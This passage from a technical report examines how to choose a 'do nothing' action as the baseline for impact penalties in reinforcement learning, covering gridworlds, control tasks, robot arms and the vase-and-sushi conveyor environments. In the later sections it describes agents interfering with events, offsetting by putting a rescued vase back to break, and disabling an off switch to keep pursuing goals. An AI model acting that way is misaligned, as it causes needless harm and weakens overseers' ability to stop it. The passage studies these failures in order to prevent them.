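To see why that policy matters, suppose each step lasts a tenth of a second. In the drifting car, a single no-op moves the car about five centimetres sideways. If a competent driver then takes over and corrects the drift, the future is almost the same as it would have been after steering, so the penalty is small. If the comparison instead assumes another 50 no-ops, the car drifts for five more seconds and crashes. Steering now appears to have an enormous impact, because it keeps the car intact while the baseline ends in a wreck. The comparison starts again at the next step and produces the same result.

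A designer can't always avoid this by looking only one step ahead, because some harmful effects take longer to appear. The designer then has to run the comparison for several steps and assume something about what the agent does during them. Turner proposes choosing an appropriate policy for this period. For a car, that might mean staying in its lane while slowing down, then stopping at the side of the road.

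I think this is a good defence of stepwise comparison, but it gives up the idea that one action can serve as the baseline.

No fixed steering command keeps a car in its lane. The car has to steer against its drift, which can be in either direction, so the safe policy must choose different actions in different states. The designer could keep ∅ for the first tenth of a second, but the designed policy would still determine most of the baseline.

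The same is true of Seaquest. If we ignore enemies, a safe policy for a submarine at the bottom is to push the stick up until the submarine reaches position 52, then centre the stick. This takes two actions and a rule for switching between them. An agent that saves its submarine has a large impact relative to 33 seconds of NOOP, but relative to the rising policy it has only done what the baseline would have done.

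Lindner and colleagues suggest much the same remedy, a policy that experts know to be safe. They warn that designing one takes time and is not always feasible, and they regard the problem as unsolved for tasks that need continuous control. There may also be more than one safe policy. One designer might have the car pull over, while another has it stay in its lane at a steady speed until a human takes the wheel. These policies put the car in different places a minute later, so the same driving would earn different penalties. The dynamics can rule out a policy that crashes, but they don't determine which of these two to use.

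A manufacturer could instead build the safe policy into the car, so that it keeps to its lane whenever nobody touches the wheel. The input that passes the untouched-controls test would then also be harmless, so a single ∅ would be enough. This would change the transition function, because the car would respond differently to that input, rather than change which input is designated ∅.

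## The "stay" move in gridworlds

A gridworld is a board of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. Most gridworlds exist only as code and have no joystick to release, but many have a move called "stay" or "wait". The move's number is only a label and varies between gridworlds. MASA's *Gridworlds*, the documentation for one software package, lists "stay in place" as action 4, after the four directions, and Cognitive AI Systems' *Key Concepts* lists "Wait" as action 0 in POGEMA, a gridworld for several agents.

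If only the agent's moves change the board, "stay" passes the unchanged-state test. It can fail in POGEMA, where other agents can move while one waits. It can also fail in MASA, which has an optional slip setting that sometimes replaces the agent's chosen action with one of the other four. If the agent slips 10% of the time, choosing "stay" in an open area results in a move 10% of the time, and no action passes the test.

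In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the agent's battery loses 5% of its charge at every step, and staying in place recharges it at 20% per step. "Stay" is therefore closer to a recharge action than to doing nothing, even though the agent remains on the same square.

### Walking into a wall

DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a collection of small test environments, normally lets the agent move only left, right, up or down. If a wall is in the way, the agent stays where it is, so "left" has the same effect as "stay" only when there is a wall to the agent's left. On an empty 5 × 5 board, "left" leaves the agent in place on the five squares of the left-hand column and moves it on the other 20.

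On a 2 × 2 board with walls around it, every square is a corner, so the agent can always stand still by walking into a wall. In the top-left corner it can do this by moving left or up, and in the bottom-right corner by moving right or down. No single move works on every square, so the agent would need a policy to stand still, much as Turner's car needs one to stay in its lane, whereas ∅ marks just one action.

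Whether an action has an effect can depend on objects as well as walls. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses a board with boxes that the agent can push. A push does nothing if another box is in the way, so the same move from the same square may work at one time and not at another. In MiniGrid, a popular family of gridworlds, the agent can pick up an object only when it is directly in front of the agent. *No Prior Mask* (2023) calls this "state-dependent" redundancy, because the pick-up action is useless in some states and necessary in others.

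Walking into a wall may differ from staying put, even though the agent remains on the same square. In *Gridworld*, an online version of a textbook example, an agent that tries to leave the board keeps its position but loses 1 point. In DeepMind's code for a game with rocks and diamonds, two switches on the floor control the rewards, and a switch flips whenever an agent standing on it takes any action other than NOOP. Both switches are next to a wall, so an agent that stands on one and walks into the wall doesn't move but changes what it will earn for rocks or diamonds.

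### Action lists with and without a stay move

FrozenLake, in which a player crosses ice without falling into holes, has no stay move. The Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake* lists only the four directions. By default the ice is slippery, and the player goes in the chosen direction or in either perpendicular direction, each with probability 1/3. A player who chooses "left" in the top-left starting corner stays put with probability 2/3, because the edge blocks movement left and up. Away from the edges, every action always moves the player.

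MiniGrid has seven actions, which are the same in most of its environments but do not always have the same effects.

| Environment | Actions that can move or turn the agent | Actions listed as staying put or unused |
|---|---|---|
| MASA's gridworlds | left, right, down, up | stay |
| FrozenLake | left, down, right, up | none |
| MiniGrid Empty | turn left, turn right, forward | pickup, drop, toggle, done |
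| MiniGrid Go To Door | turn left, turn right, forward | pickup, drop, toggle |
| MiniGrid Dynamic-Obstacles | turn left, turn right, forward | none |

The Farama Foundation's *Empty* describes an empty room in which any of the four unused actions could serve as ∅. They are duplicates, like the lift's "wait" and "hold" buttons. Using any of them lowers the reward for reaching the goal, which is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps). With a limit of 100 steps, each wasted step lowers it by 0.009. Each action also increases the step count, so the four pass the unchanged-state test only if we leave that count out of the state.

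Some researchers treat "done" as the no-op. *No Prior Mask* lists the seventh action (action 6) as "Noop", and the documentation of DI-engine, a reinforcement learning library, calls it "done/noop". That is accurate for the empty room. In the Farama Foundation's *Go To Door*, however, the agent must find a door of a given colour, and choosing "done" beside it earns the reward and ends the episode. *Software Engineering Agents for Embodied Controller Generation* (2025) also describes "done" as ending the episode if the task is complete. A researcher who set ∅ to action 6 throughout MiniGrid would therefore be using an action that can complete the task in *Go To Door*.

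The unchanged-state test can also depend on which states we count. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) includes code for a MiniGrid environment in which "pickup", "toggle" and "done" have no effect, while "drop" empties the agent's hands. If we count every state the code can represent, "drop" fails the test because it changes any state in which the agent is carrying something. But an agent that starts with empty hands can never pick anything up, so "drop" passes if we count only the states that agent can reach.

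In Dynamic-Obstacles, where obstacles move by themselves, waiting for one to pass would be useful. But according to the documentation of EnvPool, a library that runs many environments at once, the agent can only turn left, turn right or move forward. It can stay on its square by turning, but this changes the direction it faces.

### The windy gridworld

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* includes a gridworld with wind. R Documentation's *Windy_gridworld* describes it as a board with 7 rows and 10 columns, where wind in the middle columns pushes the agent upward as it moves. From left to right, the wind pushes the agent 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 0 squares. The size of the push depends on the column the agent is leaving.

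An exercise just before the book's section on Q-learning gives the agent eight moves, including the diagonals. It then asks whether the agent could do even better with a ninth action that leaves only the wind to move it.

A "stay" move could not shorten the path. The goal is seven columns to the right of the start, in the same row, and no move covers more than one column, so the agent needs at least seven steps. The eight moves already allow a seven-step path. The wind lifts the agent by 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5 rows, and the agent can cancel this by moving diagonally down and right from columns 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, and straight right from columns 3 and 7.

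The ninth action is useful for a different reason, because its definition allows the agent to move. In the four columns without wind, it leaves the agent in place. In a column with wind of strength 1, it lifts the agent one square, while "down" keeps the agent in place. Where the strength is 2, no move holds the agent in place unless the top edge stops it. No action passes the unchanged-state test on the whole board, although it is clear from the exercise which one adds nothing to the wind.

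Sutton and Barto point out, in a passage reproduced in *rl homework*, that an episode would never end if a policy kept the agent in the same state. An agent that always chooses "down" in a column with wind of strength 1 would remain in the same state even without a stay move.

The book's next exercise makes the wind random. In each windy column, the wind is equally likely to have its usual strength, be one square stronger, or be one square weaker. In a column of strength 1, "down" now holds the agent in place only a third of the time, and so does the ninth action, when the wind drops to 0. We can still describe the ninth action as moving only with the wind, but no action reliably keeps the agent in place in a windy column.

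### A corridor with a current

The unchanged-state test can also select an action that few people would call doing nothing. Suppose a corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a wall at each end. A current carries the agent one cell to the right at every step, and the agent's choice of "left", "stay" or "right" adds −1, 0 or +1 to that movement. Away from the walls, "stay" therefore moves the agent one cell right, "right" moves it two, and "left" leaves it in place.

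Under the unchanged-state test, the do-nothing action is "left", because the agent has to move against the current to hold its position. Under the switched-off test, it is "stay", because the current carries a switched-off agent one cell to the right, as it does under "stay".

At the walls, the result of "left" depends on how the program combines the agent's move with the current. It might add the two and then bring the agent back inside the corridor if the total takes it past a wall. Or it might apply them one at a time, in either order, and check for a wall after each.

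| Starting cell | stay | right | left, both added together | left, agent's move first | left, current first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

"Left" passes the full test only when the program adds the agent's movement to the current's. If the agent moves first, the left wall stops it in cell 1 and the current then carries it to cell 2. If the current comes first, the right wall stops the agent in cell 5 and it then moves to cell 4. With either order, no action passes. "Stay" gives the same result in all three versions, because the agent has no movement to put before or after the current.

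Published gridworlds differ in these details. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026), wind occasionally pushes the agent after it acts. The Farama Foundation's tutorial *Create a Custom Environment* adds the agent's move to its location, then limits the result to the board. If a current were added in the same calculation, "left" would pass. In the University at Buffalo's *Homework 1* (2012), an agent whose action would take it off the board stays in its cell. If we applied that rule to the combined movement, an agent choosing "right" in cell 4 would stay there instead of reaching cell 5.

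As with the mail in the two offices, the transition function may not show that there is a current. If the program adds the current's movement to the agent's, the transitions are the same as in a corridor of still water where the agent can hold its position, swim one cell to the right or swim two. But a switched-off agent would remain in place in the still corridor and drift in the one with a current.

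### Doing nothing as an identity element

In algebra, the equivalent of doing nothing is an identity element. For addition it is 0, because adding 0 to a number leaves it unchanged. *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (Dean, Alonso and Mondragón, 2023) treats an agent's actions in a similar way. The agent combines two actions by performing one after the other, and two sequences of actions count as equal if they lead to the same final state from every starting state.

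Dean and colleagues require every world to have an identity action, written 1, that leaves each state unchanged, and they equate it with the no-op. Performing 1 before or after any action a gives the same result as performing a alone. A world can have only one identity, just as at most one effect can pass the unchanged-state test.

The main example is a 2 × 2 board without walls, where an agent that walks off one side reappears on the other. Moving up twice or left twice returns the agent to its starting square, so two moves can together equal the identity, the action of doing nothing, even though neither does alone. "Up" and "down" have the same effect, as do "left" and "right", so every sequence of moves reduces to one of four elements: do nothing, change row, change column, or change both.

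Adding one wall makes the algebra much larger. The algebra has 26 elements if walking into the wall has the same effect as the identity action in that state, and 59 if the agent is not allowed to choose the blocked move there. Dean and colleagues conclude that the algebra depends on how the designer handles blocked moves, even when the states are the same. The blocked move differs from the identity in both versions because it still moves the agent elsewhere on the board.

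To generate these algebras, Dean and colleagues assume that the agent's actions cause every change in the world, and they leave other sources of change to future work. This assumption matters in the corridor. If we ignore it and use the version that adds the movements together, the identity element is "left". The other two versions have no identity element, and no sequence of moves can act as one, because every move takes at least two different cells to the same cell and later moves can't separate them.

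A model can include the current by describing each step as two operations, the agent's movement and the current's. "Stay" is then the identity among the agent's movements, although the complete step still carries the agent to the right. This requires the model to list the current separately, as an outside event.

### An action the designer could have left out

A gridworld's designer can choose whether to include a stay move, which may suggest that the move is conventional. For example, DeepMind's room with a conveyor belt has a setting called "noops", off by default, which adds NOOP to the four directions. Researchers can therefore run the same room with or without a do-nothing action.

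Whether an environment includes an action is a separate question from what that action does. A designer could also leave out "left", but that wouldn't make the direction it moves the agent a matter of convention. Adding "stay" changes the decision problem, as restoring the lift's "hold" would, so it is not a choice of which action to call the no-op under fixed dynamics. On a static board, "stay" is the only move that leaves the agent in place everywhere, so it is the natural no-op whenever it is available.

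Leaving out the stay move can also affect what happens when a person plays. According to a comment in DeepMind's code, the keyboard interface would send a no-op after a short delay if the game had one, but without one it waits for a key press.

The objection is stronger when the existing rules do not determine what a new action would do. In the corridor they do, because the current would carry the agent one cell to the right if a designer added an action with no movement of its own. On FrozenLake's slippery ice, the player can slip in either direction perpendicular to the chosen one, but "stay" has no direction, so the designer would have to decide whether a player who stands still can slide. Either answer would fit the rules for the other four moves.

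## Zero thrust and zero torque in control tasks

In control tasks, an agent moves something by applying a force, a torque (a turning force) or an engine's thrust, which is one term in the equation of motion. When that term is zero, gravity and momentum determine what happens, so it is usually clear what an idle action would do, unlike on FrozenLake's ice.

In Mountain Car, a car sits in a valley and must reach a flag on the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* lists three actions, 0 (accelerate left), 1 (don't accelerate) and 2 (accelerate right). At position x, the velocity v changes by this rule:

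next v = v + 0.001 × (action − 1) − 0.0025 × cos(3x)

Under action 1, the engine's term is zero but the gravity term remains, so the car stays still only if it is already at rest at the bottom of the valley, where x is about −0.52.

The other two actions can also hold a resting car in place. Accelerating right balances gravity at x = −0.39 and x = 0.39, and accelerating left does so at x = −0.66. Symmetry distinguishes action 1 from both. If we ignore the walls and the flag, mirroring the valley swaps left and right acceleration but leaves action 1 unchanged, just as turning the lift shaft upside down left "hold" unchanged.

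Acrobot is a chain of two links hanging from a fixed point, with a motor at the joint between them. The agent must swing the free end above a line. The middle action in the Farama Foundation's *Acrobot* applies zero torque, so both links swing freely. The chain starts almost straight down, so an agent that only takes this action never gives it enough energy to reach the line. The agent loses 1 point per step until the episode ends after about 500 steps.

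| Task | What action 0 does | Action without force, torque or thrust | Motion under that action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | accelerates left | 1 | the car rolls with the slope |
| Acrobot | applies a torque of −1 | 1 | the links swing freely |
| Lunar Lander | nothing | 0 | the lander falls |
| Cart Pole | pushes left | none | – |

The numbers are again only labels. In the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous*, where the agent chooses any force between −1 and 1, no force is 0 instead of 1 as in the discrete version.

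### Falling and hovering

In the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, the agent can fire the main engine, fire one of two side engines, or "do nothing". Under "do nothing" the lander falls, and the agent loses 100 points if it crashes. The main engine is either off or at full power, so to hover, the agent must switch between firing it and "do nothing" so that the average thrust equals the lander's weight. The agent loses 0.3 points for each frame in which it fires the main engine.

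A mirror reflection swaps the side engines but leaves both "do nothing" and the main engine unchanged, so symmetry alone does not identify the idle action. It can still be identified from the lander's motion, because with the engines off the lander accelerates downward at the same rate at any tilt, while the main engine's thrust changes direction as the lander tilts.

Lunar Lander also has a continuous version, in which the agent sends one number for the main engine and one for the side engines, both between −1 and 1. The main engine is off below 0, and its power rises from 50% at 0 to 100% at 1. The side engines are off between −0.5 and 0.5. By these documented rules, an agent that sends two zeros fires the main engine at half power. Every engine stays off for a quarter of the range of possible commands, and a designer chose the limits of that region, as with the joystick threshold.

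Cart Pole has no zero action. The agent must keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* has two actions, which push left and right with the same fixed force. They are mirror images of each other, so nothing in the motion could single out either one as idle. If a designer added an action with no push, the equations of motion would already determine its effect, and the pole would topple unless it was perfectly balanced.

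### An arm holding a weight

Suppose a light, horizontal arm turns on a motorized joint and carries a 1 kg weight 0.5 m from the joint. Gravity pulls the weight down with 9.81 newtons, so the motor must supply 9.81 × 0.5, or about 4.9 newton-metres, to hold it. With zero torque, and ignoring friction, the weight drops 5 cm in the first tenth of a second and swings through its lowest point after 0.42 seconds.

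In many robots, a controller converts the agent's command into a motor torque. The effect of a zero command depends on the kind of command the controller takes.

| Kind of command | Effect of sending zero, if the controller works perfectly |
|---|---|
| Torque | the arm falls |
| Velocity | the arm stays where it is |
| Position | the arm moves to the pose numbered zero |
| Change of position | the arm stays where it is |

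The pose assigned to zero might be horizontal, straight down or anything else. If a designer scales commands from −1 to 1 evenly over a joint's range, zero is the middle of that range, or 45° for a joint that turns from −30° to 120°.

Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, write that actions are vectors and "the actuator gives them meaning". Their velocity actuator applies a torque of K(v′ − v), where v is the joint's speed, v′ is the target speed and K is a constant. With v′ = 0, the torque is −Kv, which resists motion but is zero when the joint is at rest. This controller therefore cannot hold up a weight by itself. Our arm would sink at the speed where the resistance equals gravity's torque of 4.9 newton-metres. That speed is 7° per second at K = 40, the value that Sangwan and Zhang (2026),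 in *Same Label, Different Interface*, used for a simulated robot's four strongest joints.

A controller can prevent this by cancelling gravity separately or by keeping track of where the arm should be. For example, the velocity controller in *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* (Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues, 2023) adds up the target speeds to get a target position, then pulls the joint towards it.

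A zero command may also not take full effect immediately. In most of Sangwan and Zhang's tests, software smooths the commands by adding 20% of the new command to 80% of the previous smoothed one. If an agent switches from a steady command of 1 to 0, the robot first receives 0.8, then 0.64. The value takes 11 commands, or about three-quarters of a second, to fall below 0.1. Sticky actions can similarly delay an Atari game's NOOP, but they do so at random.

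### The same arm with gravity cancelled

A designer can change what zero torque does without touching the arm. Let q be the arm's angle above the horizontal. Gravity then turns the arm downward with a torque of 4.9 cos q. Suppose the agent no longer sends the motor torque τ directly, but a command u, to which the controller adds enough torque to cancel gravity:

τ = u + 4.9 cos q

If the agent sends u = 0, the motor supplies 4.9 newton-metres when the arm is horizontal, 2.45 at 60° and nothing when it points straight up. An arm at rest now stays at rest at any angle, whereas before u = 0 let it fall. To let the arm fall now, the agent must send u = −4.9 cos q.

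The arm can still make every motion it could before, as long as the designer also converts the torque limits. If the motor can supply between −10 and 10 newton-metres, u must run from −14.9 to 5.1 when the arm is horizontal. Limiting u to between −10 and 10 would rule out some torques the motor can supply.

This is a form of relabelling, but the new label for a torque depends on the arm's angle. Holding the arm still used to require a different torque at each angle, so it required a policy. Under the new labels, one command holds the arm at any angle, but letting it fall requires a policy. If the designer keeps the symbol ∅ on the command numbered zero, relabelling the commands also changes which torque the no-op applies.

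The results of the tests from the beginning of the report depend on this choice. Suppose switching the arm off cuts its motor and lets it fall. Zero then passes the switched-off test under torque commands, but no single value of u passes under the new commands, because matching the fall takes a different value at each angle. No single command passes the unchanged-state test in either version, since a moving arm keeps moving under u = 0. If we apply that test only to arms at rest, u = 0 passes in the new version, but still no single command passes in the old one.

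Manufacturers often build gravity compensation into their robots, so an agent doesn't have to supply it. Franka Robotics provides an example program that commands zero torque at all seven joints of its arm while the robot compensates for gravity. Universal Robots' *direct_torque(torques, friction_comp=True)*, a command for setting joint torques, also always compensates for gravity. A program must repeat the command at every time step, 500 times a second, or the robot returns to position control. Sending zero torque therefore differs from sending nothing. If someone leaned on the arm, it would presumably give way under zero-torque commands but push back if the program sent nothing.

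Varin, Grossman and Kuindersma (2019) made the same change in *A Comparison of Action Spaces for Learning Manipulation Tasks*, adding gravity compensation to direct torque control to improve training.

### Torque, velocity and position commands compared

Aljalbout and colleagues tested how much the kind of command affects learning. They trained more than 250 agents in simulation to control a seven-joint Franka arm, using 13 kinds of command, including torque, velocity and position. The agents learned either to reach a given point or to push a wooden box to a target. The researchers trained five policies for each kind of command and task, then tried the best three on a real arm. The table gives average success rates for three of the 13 kinds of command.

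| Command | Reaching, simulated | Reaching, real | Pushing, simulated | Pushing, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | 100% | 64% | 40% | not tested |
| Joint velocity | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| Joint position | 100% | 6% | 87% | 4% |

The torque policies for pushing were too jerky to run safely near a table. Aljalbout and colleagues attribute torque control's poor transfer to the lack of feedback outside the policy, which lets every difference between the simulated and the real arm affect the motion. Position policies tended to command large jumps that the arm could not make in one step. When the commands instead specified changes from the arm's current position, success at reaching with the real arm rose from 6% to 86%. This made zero mean "stay here" instead of "go to a fixed pose", but it also limited the size of the jumps, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of changing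 what zero means.

Two interfaces can give zero the same meaning and still differ greatly. Sangwan and Zhang compared two position interfaces in which zero tells the joint to stay where it is. Nonzero commands specified movements 67 to 105 times larger in one interface than in the other. On both peg insertion and gear meshing, all ten trained policies succeeded in at least half of their test runs with the smaller scale, and none did with the larger scale.

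Performance also doesn't show that one kind of command is the right one. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) compared torque, velocity and position control on standard benchmark tasks and found that none was best on all of them. Torque control did worst on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, but on a walking task it did better than the alternative the paper examined.

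### Cutting the power or keeping it on

Engineers who build industrial machines have to specify what "stop" means. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarizes the three categories of stop defined in IEC 60204-1, an international safety standard for machines' electrical equipment. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings it to rest under control, but leaves the power on.

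Whether an arm falls when its power is cut depends on its brakes. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as possible in a category 0 stop, and the arm may leave its programmed path. If our example arm has a brake that engages when the power fails, it holds the weight without using electricity; without a brake, the weight falls. After a category 2 stop, the motor can hold the weight by continuing to supply 4.9 newton-metres.

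Wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor manufacturer's glossary entry, allows categories 0 and 1, but not category 2, for shutdown in case of danger. One likely reason is that a faulty controller could set a powered arm moving again. Category 0 is also risky, because an arm that leaves its path may hit something it would have avoided in a controlled stop.

The switched-off test therefore requires us to specify which part is off. If the agent's program stops while the controller keeps running, the arm may hold its pose under power. If the motor loses power too, whether the arm holds its pose depends on the brakes.

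### Zero energy as the physical default

One could reply that there is a physical reason to favour one kind of zero, the action that supplies no energy. A motor's mechanical power is its torque multiplied by the joint's speed, so zero torque is the only torque whose mechanical power is zero at every speed. A motor that holds an arm still also does no mechanical work, but if the arm is rising at 0.5 radians per second, cancelling gravity with a torque of 4.9 newton-metres takes about 2.5 watts.

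A motor exerting torque uses electricity even when the arm is still, because the current that produces the torque heats the motor's windings. *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes 87.6% of a simulated arm's energy use to this kind of heating, although the arm was making fast movements rather than holding a pose. An engineer could therefore identify the zero-torque action on a motor without a brake by measuring its power use, whatever number the designer had assigned to that action.

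The reply works well for Mountain Car, Acrobot and Lunar Lander, which each have one action that leaves the motor or engines off. That action is a natural no-op in the report's sense. Cart Pole has no such action.

Even where the energy rule selects an action, the resulting motion depends on design choices, such as whether the arm has a brake. Simulated muscles are similarly dependent on design. *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL* (Peng and van de Panne, 2016) trained walking and running figures whose muscles combine a contracting part with passive springs. At zero activation the contracting part exerts no force, but the springs in a stretched muscle still pull on the joint.

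The rule also doesn't identify the safe action, since a natural no-op can be harmful. For example, a lander that uses no fuel crashes. It doesn't identify what people expect either. Someone working under a robot arm who asks it to do nothing wants it to keep still, even if that takes 4.9 newton-metres of torque.

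## The vase on the conveyor belt: penalties measured from the no-op

A reward function that covers only the task gives the agent no reason to avoid damaging anything else. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that must get from one point to another as quickly as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. If the reward depends only on speed, the agent breaks the vase. A designer could deduct points for broken vases, but would then have to think of every other object worth protecting. Forbidding all irreversible changes would be too strict, because some tasks require them, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

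An impact penalty is a compromise. At each step the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}),

where r is the reward for the task, s_{t+1} is the state the agent has reached, s′_{t+1} is the baseline state, d measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by breaking the vase but not the reward for the omelette. Turner and colleagues add that designers often get a reward function wrong and correct it later. The correction comes too late if the agent has already broken the equipment it needs for the corrected task.

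### Sushi and a vase on a belt

Krakovna and colleagues built two gridworlds with conveyor belts to compare baselines. In Sushi, the belt carries a dish one square to the right each time the agent acts, towards a hungry person who eats it at the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. On the way, the agent can leave the dish alone or knock it off the belt by stepping into its square. Both routes take the same number of steps.

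Suppose the baseline is the starting state, in which nobody has eaten the sushi. Once the person eats it, the agent can't restore that state, so it receives a penalty for the person's action. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt before the person eats it, a behaviour known as interference.

The inaction baseline, which is the state that would have resulted from taking ∅ at every step since the start, removes this incentive. The person eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent receives no penalty for it.

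In Vase, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. In the inaction baseline, the vase stays on the belt and breaks. After the agent rescues the vase and collects its points, the room differs from the baseline at every remaining step, and the agent incurs a penalty each time. It can stop the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break, which is called offsetting. The wiki entry *low impact* gives the example of an AI that cures cancer and then takes other actions to keep the number of deaths per year constant.

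Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. The agent may be penalized once for rescuing the vase, but the comparison at the next step starts with the vase already safe. The no-op, ∅, leaves it there, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back on the belt.

| Baseline | Steps at which ∅ replaces the agent's action | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | none | the agent takes the dish | the vase stays safe |
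| Inaction | all steps since the start | the person eats | the agent usually puts the vase back |
| Stepwise inaction | the latest step | the person eats | the vase stays safe |

The table gives the results for relative reachability and attainable utility, the two ways of measuring change described below. Krakovna and colleagues scored behaviour from 0 (undesired) to 1 (desired) and averaged the scores over 20 runs. In Sushi, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8, because it had no reason to prefer either route. Adding a penalty with the starting-state baseline lowered the score to 0.

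### Effects that arrive later

Applying ∅ once doesn't show every effect. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the stepwise baseline contains a breaking vase too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use inaction rollouts, which apply ∅ repeatedly from both the agent's new state and the baseline state and compare the two futures. The vase breaks in only one of them, so the agent is penalized when it puts the vase on the belt.

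Rollouts still don't give the agent a reason to undo what it has started. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (writing online as Vika, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Once the door is open, ∅ leaves it open, so a stepwise penalty gives the agent no incentive to close it.

In another example, the agent drives a car and accelerates towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. If the agent then takes ∅, the car keeps its speed. Accelerating therefore incurs a penalty for the predicted accident, whether or not the agent brakes later. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome and incurs no further penalty, while braking would probably incur one. Under the original inaction baseline, the car would still be parked, so the agent would have a reason to stop at the light.

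Some offsetting is therefore desirable. Vika suggests returning to the inaction baseline and changing the task reward instead, for example by rewarding the agent at every step while the vase is whole. The agent would then lose later rewards if it broke the vase. When asked whether a baseline should describe what ought to happen, Vika replied that it describes what happens by default. Its purpose is to filter out changes the agent didn't cause.

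### Relative reachability

A baseline also needs a measure of distance between states. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which counts how many states have become harder to reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ_r^N],

where N is the number of steps policy π takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ_r = 0.99, a state five steps away has reachability 0.99⁵, or 0.95, and a state the agent can never reach has reachability 0. The penalty is the average loss over all states in the set S:

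d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0).

The maximum ensures that only losses count. An agent that breaks a hundred vases loses access to more states than one that breaks a single vase, so it receives a larger penalty. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, penalizes both equally.

∅ produces the baseline state s′_t under either inaction baseline, though it does not appear in this formula. It also produces the later states if the designer adds rollouts. The rollouts make no difference in a room where nothing moves by itself and ∅ leaves the agent in place, because each further ∅ returns the same state.

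The formula also explains an exception in the Vase results. With γ_r = 1, delays don't affect the penalty. The agent can still break a rescued vase by putting it back on the belt, so no state has become unreachable and there is no penalty to offset. With γ_r = 0.99, the states with a broken vase are a few steps further away than in the baseline, so there is a small penalty at every step. The agents that received this penalty put the vase back.

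### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure change by its effect on goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, extra goals that the agent is not trying to achieve. Q_i(s, a) is the value Q(s, a) calculated for goal i instead of the task. The penalty adds up the differences from ∅:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

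Unlike relative reachability, attainable utility preservation penalizes gains in the agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch can pursue almost any goal for longer, and Turner and colleagues want to penalize that gain.

The size of the penalty depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, so they divide it by

SCALE(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅).

The agent is then trained on

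R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s),

where R is the task reward and λ, like β above, sets the penalty's weight.

The lift from the beginning of the report can serve as an example. Suppose "hold" is ∅ and the only auxiliary goal is the earlier one of ending steps on floor 3. The Q values in the first table then give these scaled penalties, before multiplication by λ:

| Car stands on | up | down | hold (∅) |
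|---|---|---|---|
| Floor 1 | 0.9 / 8.1 = 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor 2 | 1 / 9 = 0.11 | 0.9 / 9 = 0.10 | 0 |
| Floor 3 | 0 | 1 / 10 = 0.10 | 0 |

The last column contains only zeros because subtracting Q(s, ∅) from itself gives zero, whatever ∅ does. If somebody designated a "demolish the building" button as ∅, pressing it would incur no penalty. A zero penalty therefore can't be evidence that an action does nothing.

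∅ has several roles in AUP:

| Where ∅ enters | Its role |
|---|---|
| Action list | the agent can choose it at no penalty |
| PENALTY | the agent compares every action with it |
| SCALE | its value is the unit in which the penalty counts |
| Rollout after action a | the agent takes a, then ∅ repeatedly |
| Rollout for the baseline | the agent takes ∅ from the start of the comparison |

The no-op also determines SCALE, the denominator of the penalty. If the auxiliary goals are worth little after ∅, the denominator is small and the same difference produces a larger penalty. The *low impact* entry warns against such fractions, because a denominator close to zero can make an agent devote itself to avoiding enormous but very unlikely penalties. Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to scale by the penalty of some mild action instead, but the designer then has to choose that action.

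Turner and colleagues criticize another measure, empowerment, for being too sensitive to how a designer encodes the actions. AUP does not have this problem, because relabelling moves ∅ along with its action and leaves every penalty the same. However, designating a different action as ∅ can change both PENALTY and SCALE.

### Three meanings of inaction

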